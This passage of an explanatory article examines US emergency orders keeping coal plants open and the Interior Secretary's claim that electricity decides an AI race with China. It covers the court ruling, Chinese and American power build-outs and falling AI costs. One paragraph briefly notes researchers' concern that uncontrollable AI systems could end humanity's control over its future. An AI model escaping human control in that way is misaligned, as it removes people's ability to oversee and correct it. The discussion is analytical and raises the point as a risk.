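Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first Campbell order and won on 11 September 2026. A unanimous three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit held in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Cornelia Pillard, that section 202(c) applies only when a shortage threatens substantial harm and calls for immediate action by the Energy Department itself, because the states cannot or will not deal with it.

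The judges reached this conclusion partly from the order of the statute's provisions. Section 202(a) helps states and utilities plan together, 202(b) lets them ask federal regulators for help, and 202(c), which lets the department act without being asked, comes last. The judges also relied on nearly a century in which states have decided which power plants to build and close. Michigan's regulators and MISO, the grid operator for Michigan and 14 other states, had approved Campbell's closure after finding that the replacements would be reliable, cheaper and cleaner, and would more than make up for the lost power.

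At the hearing in May, Pillard had asked what would stop the law from becoming "carte blanche for a very interested energy secretary", Utility Dive reported. Robert Stander, for the government, said that every order needed substantial evidence in proportion to its scope, but he conceded that the question was difficult "because the statute is open-ended". That open-endedness is also the government's best argument, since Congress wrote "other causes" into the law and let the department judge what would best meet an emergency. The judges answered that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

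No grid operator appears to have asked for the orders that kept the seven plants open. When MISO and PJM approved the Campbell and Eddystone closures, respectively, neither had found a reliability problem. But PJM publicly supported the Eddystone order after Wright issued it.

The ruling has had little practical effect so far. The order that the judges struck down had expired in August 2025, and Wright had replaced it five times. Complaints to the Department of Energy also move slowly. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, and others asked it in September 2025 to reconsider the second Campbell order, which expired in November. The department replied the following January in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026).

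On the day of the ruling, Wright renewed the order for Centralia. He renewed the orders for Schahfer, Culley and Craig within two weeks and the order for Campbell in November. In late October the department asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports that a group of states led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the panel had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid". Challenges to orders for other plants are still pending.

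### The link to AI

Wright's formal finding for Campbell in August 2025 cites a shortage of electricity, a shortage of power plants and "other causes". It does not cite a sudden increase in demand, the emergency listed in the law that best fits AI. His finding for Stanton, attached to a court filing by the Environmental Defense Fund (2026), also begins with a shortage of electricity. His recent public case for the orders is about winter. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), which announced Campbell's seventh order, cites the cold spell of early 2026 and claims that coal plants under orders have prevented blackouts and "likely saved lives", but does not mention data centers.

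AI is part of the case because of a study that the department published in July 2025. The study assumed that peak demand would grow by 101 GW by 2030, with data centers accounting for 50 GW of that. It estimated that demand exceeded supply for 8.1 hours a year at present, and that this would rise to 817 hours if owners closed the 104 GW of plants they had planned to close. Even if they closed none, it would still rise to about 270 hours.

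This is the closest thing to a test of Burgum's proposal, and it partly supports it. Keeping every plant open, including gas and oil as well as coal, would remove two-thirds of the shortage but leave the country with 33 times as many hours of shortage as it has now. The department said it did not expect real blackouts on this scale, because grid operators would not let that much load connect. It described the hours as a measure of the AI and data center growth that could not happen.

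The study also assumed that developers would add only 209 GW of new plants by 2030. At the pace of 2025 and 2026, they could add more than half of that in two years. Inside Climate News reported that Stander cited the study in court as evidence for the Campbell order, although the department had not finished the study when Wright issued the first order.

The plants' locations also give Burgum's argument little support. Eddystone is on the PJM grid, which has the largest cluster of data centers and whose operator expects a power shortage, but Eddystone does not burn coal. The six coal plants are all on other grids. Some may well be near new data centers, but the orders do not reserve the plants' power for those centers.

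The best figure for how much any of the plants ran is for Stanton, which generated 66,230 megawatt-hours between 31 January and 6 February 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026). The unit averaged nearly 400 megawatts, so it was clearly useful in the storm. But it was still in normal service at the time, and the order to keep it from closing came four months later. After seeing how the unit performed in the storm, its owner, the Orlando Utilities Commission, still planned to shut it down.

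The two sides contradict each other on whether the Campbell coal plant was needed. Earthjustice maintains that nobody needed its power at any point in the first year. Even records of heavy use would not settle the question, because a coal plant can run for months in place of other plants that were ready to run.

Some of the storm orders included data centers as a source of power. In January 2026 Wright told grid operators that he would let them call on the backup generators that many large customers keep for blackouts. Orders for Texas, PJM and the Carolinas that month specifically let operators use generators at data centers as a last resort. It is not clear how much the operators used them.

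Keeping old plants open could also discourage new ones. Benjamin Chagnon, a lawyer for the environmental groups, told the court that Campbell's uncertain future could distort MISO's capacity auctions, whose prices developers use to judge when a region needs more power. He said that uncertainty over whether up to 1,560 megawatts will be available "crowds out other investment". He did not estimate how much investment the region had lost. But a developer planning a plant for 2030 has to guess whether Campbell will still be open, and Wright's order runs only until 12 February.

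## Whether electricity decides an AI race with China

Burgum wanted those coal plants open because of China. This part of his case has four premises: the United States and China are in a race to lead in AI that either can lose, electricity decides who wins, China is adding electricity faster, and losing would be an existential threat to the United States, whereas climate change is not.

Burgum put the second premise most strongly two months after CERAWeek, when David Friedberg interviewed him for the *All-In* podcast. He said the AI arms race is "really driven by access to electricity", according to The Singju Post's (2025) transcript. He also recalled telling his Houston audience that the five biggest American technology companies had come to the conference with $300 billion to invest, and that they were there to buy power, not to sell software. The CNBC and Bloomberg reports leave out this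 part of the speech.

The first premise is vaguer, because Burgum did not say what winning the race would mean. A country can lead in AI for a few months and then fall behind without any permanent loss. A lead would be decisive if the leader could use its AI to build better AI faster than anyone could catch up, or to win a war. Wright hinted at the second possibility in his remarks on defense. Burgum came closest to it when he spoke of a "serious cyberwar". The word usually means that one state is attacking another's computer systems, but Burgum was describing how fast China was moving. As The Star quotes him, he gave no example of an attack and did not say whether China was moving fast on AI, power plants or both.

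### A threat to whom

According to CNBC's report on NBC Miami's site, the two existential threats were an Iranian nuclear weapon and a Chinese victory in AI. CNBC paraphrased that passage, so Burgum's later statements are the best guide to what he meant. Outside the White House a week after the speech, he called the contrast between the United States and China on baseload power "a real existential threat to our country", according to E&E News. Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming* quotes him as saying at a Semafor summit in Washington that April that the real threat was "perhaps around getting a nuclear weapon or losing the AI arms race to China". "Around" is almost certainly a mishearing of "Iran", so the quotation supports CNBC's summary.

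Burgum described the threat in March as one to "our country" and on the podcast in May as one "to the planet and to America". Losing to China could do great harm to America without endangering the planet, so the wider claim needs its own argument. Burgum supplied part of one when he said that innovation will solve whatever problems climate change brings, and that innovation needs electricity. Schonhardt and Hiar (2025) report in *Burgum* that he shortened this to "What's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race" in September 2025 at Gastech, a gas industry conference in Italy. This argument gives a reason to want electricity and perhaps AI, but it does not explain why it matters which country leads, because a Chinese laboratory could also invent a better battery.

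Burgum also made climate change sound like a small threat when he dismissed "one degree of climate change in the year 2100". Schonhardt and Hiar point out that burning fossil fuels has already warmed the world by at least 1.2 degrees Celsius, though Burgum may have meant one degree more.

The two reporters asked the Interior Department how the technology race threatened people's existence. Its spokeswoman, Aubrie Spady, did not answer. She called their questions "sensational and ill-informed" and said that winning was "critical to America now, and for generations to come", which is a weaker claim than calling the race existential.

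Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, came closer to an explanation. In *To win the AI race*, Webster (2025) argues that if China's Communist Party achieved global technological dominance through AI, nobody could be sure where Xi Jinping's ambitions would stop. Webster also thinks the party is careless about technological risks and handles crises badly, and cites its failure to warn other countries adequately about COVID-19. These are reasons to prefer an American lead, but they don't show how having the better AI would lead to dominating the world, which is the step that would turn a setback into an existential threat.

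When AI safety researchers talk about existential risk from AI, they usually mean a different danger, which is that AI systems themselves, perhaps ones that people can no longer control, could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. An American system could do this as easily as a Chinese one. A race could make it more likely, since each side has a reason to skip any precaution that would slow it down. Anyone who worries about both dangers has to weigh them against each other. Neither CNBC nor Bloomberg reported Burgum addressing this second danger in Houston, and the reports of his remarks in April and September 2025 do not mention it either.

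### What "the only way" means

Read literally, Burgum's sentence means that the United States will lose without electricity. It does not mean that electricity is enough to win, since a country with plenty of power could still lose for lack of chips, engineers or ideas. Hardly anyone disputes the literal claim. An essay by Andrey Pochelyntsev in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review* made much the same point in November 2026, under the heading "No power, no AI". *The Race to Power AI* (2026) adds that a data center needs a grid connection on time as well as power plants somewhere in the country.

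The claim matters for policy only if electricity is what the United States will run short of first. Wright said something close to this in Houston, where he took talent and companies as given and energy as the missing piece. Joseph Dominguez, the head of the power company Constellation Energy, told Bloomberg there that electricity made up less than 10 percent of the hyperscalers' overall costs. If its price doubled, their costs would rise by less than 10 percent, and companies spending on the scale of Alphabet, which planned to invest $75 billion that year, would probably pay. High electricity prices are therefore unlikely to hold American AI back, but it could be held back if companies cannot get power at any price where they want to build.

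Webster has a longer list of what the country needs: tighter controls on chip exports, more investment, a trained workforce, closer work with allies, and then new power plants and transmission lines. These inputs multiply each other. The computing a country can do equals the electricity its data centers use times the work its chips do per unit of electricity, and the results it gets from that computing depend on its algorithms. If Chinese chips did half as much work per unit of electricity as American ones, China could make up the difference with twice the electricity, but only if it could also get twice as many chips with the same power rating. An algorithm that halves the computing needed for a result is worth as much as doubling the power supply, and it requires no new power plants.

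### DeepSeek and the falling cost of AI

Wright's rule that more energy yields more intelligence holds as long as chips and algorithms stay the same. An operator with more electricity can run more chips, train a larger model or answer more questions. But chips and algorithms change. Two months before Wright's speech, DeepSeek claimed to have matched or nearly matched the American models with less money and energy. Webster writes that many analysts doubted its figures, but almost all accepted that the company had achieved something serious. Even a weaker version of the claim counts against Wright's rule, because it means that a company can gain on its rivals without using more energy than they do.

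AI has become much cheaper since then. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Electricity is a small part of that cost, but a model that needs less time on the chips generally needs less power too. The amount of intelligence a gigawatt can produce is therefore changing quickly, and a country a year behind in its methods may need several times the power to get the same result.

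The usual reply is the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for them. Webster applies the idea to AI. If each task needs a tenth of the electricity, total use still rises when people run more than ten times as many tasks. Pochelyntsev cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure that AI data centers' power consumption rose 50 percent in 2025. Efficiency gains did not prevent that increase, but the figure doesn't prove that they caused it, since companies were also building larger models.

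The executives in Houston who dismissed DeepSeek were right about demand, but the Jevons paradox is little help in judging whether energy determines who leads. If American and Chinese companies both use every gigawatt they can get, the ones with better chips and methods will still get more from each. But methods spread, as when DeepSeek published its model for anyone to download. An advantage that rivals can copy within months may matter less in the end than power plants, which take years to build.

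### What China has built

Burgum told Friedberg that China had "brought on" 94.5 GW of coal power in the previous year, the equivalent of 94 Denvers, or of New York and California together. *When coal won't step aside*, a review of Chinese coal projects in 2024, found that developers started construction on 94.5 GW that year, while only 30.5 GW entered service. The review is by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group that wants China to phase coal down, and Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants worldwide. Burgum had counted plants under construction as finished and so overstated the new supply threefold. The mistake would have been easy to make, because Global Energy Monitor's own summary (Qin and Shearer, 2025) gives the first figure without the second.

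Burgum would have been much closer a year later. China commissioned 78 GW of coal plants in 2025, the most in a decade, according to CREA's *Built to peak*. *‘Rush’ for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (Patel, 2026) puts the additions to the grid at 95 GW. But China added far more solar and wind, 315 GW and 119 GW, according to official figures in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026).

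| China, in GW | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plants that started construction | 94.5 | 83 | 25.4 |
| Coal plants that entered service | 30.5 | 78 | 30 |
| New wind and solar | 356 | 434 | about 110 |

The coal figures for 2026 come from CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026). The last wind and solar figure is the difference between two official totals. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) gives 1,840 GW at the end of 2025, and Xinhua's *China's coal-fired power output share falls below 50 pct for first time* (2026) gives 1,950 GW six months later.

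China's total generating capacity grew by about 540 GW in 2025, ten times what American developers added. Burgum was right that China is building faster, and his coal figure, even with the mistake, understated the gap. Wind and solar made up 80 percent of the growth. Subtracting coal as well leaves perhaps 10 to 30 GW for nuclear, hydropower and everything else, so new reactors can have added only a little.

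China's wind and solar farms run at only about 15 percent of capacity on average, judging by their 22 percent share of the country's electricity output in 2025. At that rate, the 434 GW of wind and solar would average about 65 GW. The 78 GW of new coal would average 40 GW, because Chinese coal plants now run at about 51 percent of capacity, according to Patel. At full capacity, the new coal plants could produce more than the wind and solar farms' average, even on a still night. China seems to be paying for them partly for that reason. It paid coal plants more than about $14 billion in 2024 for being available, and it also added 74 GW of storage in 2025.

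In that year clean energy met all the growth in China's electricity demand, and coal generation fell. This is hard to reconcile with Burgum's view that a country wins by adding baseload. Some evidence does support him. Coal still produced 49.7 percent of China's electricity in the first half of 2026, and its output rose 3.4 percent from a year earlier. Coal also generates about 70 percent of the power that Chinese data centers use, according to the IEA figures in Pochelyntsev's essay. But the government requires new data centers in its national hubs to get 80 percent of their electricity from clean sources, Schonhardt and Hiar report.

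CREA estimates that China's grids also wasted 360 terawatt-hours of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, including unreported waste. That is an average of 83 GW, more than Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects all American data centers to draw in 2030. Burgum could fairly blame the building of intermittent plants that produce power at the wrong hours, while CREA puts much of the blame on contracts that reserve a large share of demand for coal. Either way, China has more electricity than it can deliver to customers, and a shortage of power plants does not limit its AI. The government is responding partly by moving the computing. Under its Eastern Data, Western Computing project, companies train models in the west, where building and running a data center costs 50 to 70 percent of what it does in the east, and keep services that need a quick response near the big cities.

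Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told Schonhardt and Hiar that anyone who believes the competition is existential should want more of every kind of power. The administration had instead stopped work on offshore wind farms that were nearly complete. Jesse Jenkins, an energy modeler at Princeton, called its moves against clean energy "the single biggest threat" to America's ability to shape AI. Burgum would presumably reply that intermittent power does not help, but it saves gas for the hours when the wind drops, and finishing a wind farm costs much less than starting one. Burgum said in April 2025 that the White House had shown no "hostility" to renewables, days after his department had left wind and solar out of a new 28-day permitting process.

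Webster shares Burgum's fear of China but agrees more with the critics. He would delay closing a few coal plants because he thinks beating China matters more, but he does not expect coal to power American AI. He says solar farms can be built in 12 to 18 months once they have permits, and that a country that rules out some energy sources will fight "with one hand tied behind its back".

### The race in late 2026

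Electricity alone does not decide the AI race. China has far more generating capacity than America, but its best AI models are some months behind the most capable publicly available ones, which now come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Friedberg put China's capacity at three times America's in 2025, and it had grown to 4,160 GW by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026).

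National electricity totals are a poor measure of who will win. The IEA estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, less than 5 percent of what China generates in a year. Both countries have enough electricity for AI if they can get it to the right places. China has been better at building power infrastructure, while the United States has been better at chips and models. The United States could still lose its lead if data centers there can't be finished because they lack grid connections. It's much harder to see how China could use its electricity to win the race without better chips.

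The United States is building gas power faster than China. Martos counts 52 GW of gas plants under construction in the United States and 24 GW in China in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, a Global Energy Monitor report from August 2026. Of the American total, 16.9 GW will supply data centers directly. Developers have proposed 378 GW in all, compared with an existing fleet of 512 GW, according to Heatmap News' *The U.S. Is Building Natural Gas Power Twice as Fast as China* (2026).

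Much of this capacity will never operate. Geman and Harder (2026) report in *Gas hype vs. reality* that about 86 percent of the 378 GW is not yet under construction, and that historically about 30 percent of proposed American gas plants have reached operation. Michael Thomas of the research firm Cleanview told them that 30 percent would mean about 11 GW a year over a decade, slightly above the average for 2005 to 2024, and that he expected less. Gas turbine manufacturers have order backlogs of several years, so some developers are installing smaller engines instead. China has mostly built other kinds of power plants. It commissioned 30 GW of coal plants in the first half of 2026, while American developers opened 2.7 GW of fossil plants of any kind.

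By 21 May 2026, when he spoke to an oil and gas conference in Bismarck, North Dakota, Burgum was making the case for AI in other terms. "What is AI going to do for me? Well, how about cure cancer?" he asked, and described a Mayo Clinic project to look for early signs of pancreatic cancer in scans. Orledge (2026), in *Burgum touts AI data centers, calls Iran war ‘gift to the world’*, reports that he dismissed worries about data centers' water use as a "red herring" and said the centers would make electricity cheaper. He had also taken up Wright's idea of AI as manufacturing. He said North Dakota could turn its gas into electricity, turn the electricity into intelligence, and ship it out by fiber-optic cable, which "no one has figured out how to protest".

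The change of emphasis may partly reflect the audience, which had gas to sell, and growing opposition to data centers. Orledge quotes nothing about China from the speech. Burgum did mention Iran, the other threat he had named in Houston, because the United States had been at war with it since February. He called the war, which had helped push the price of oil to about $102 a barrel, "a gift to the world".
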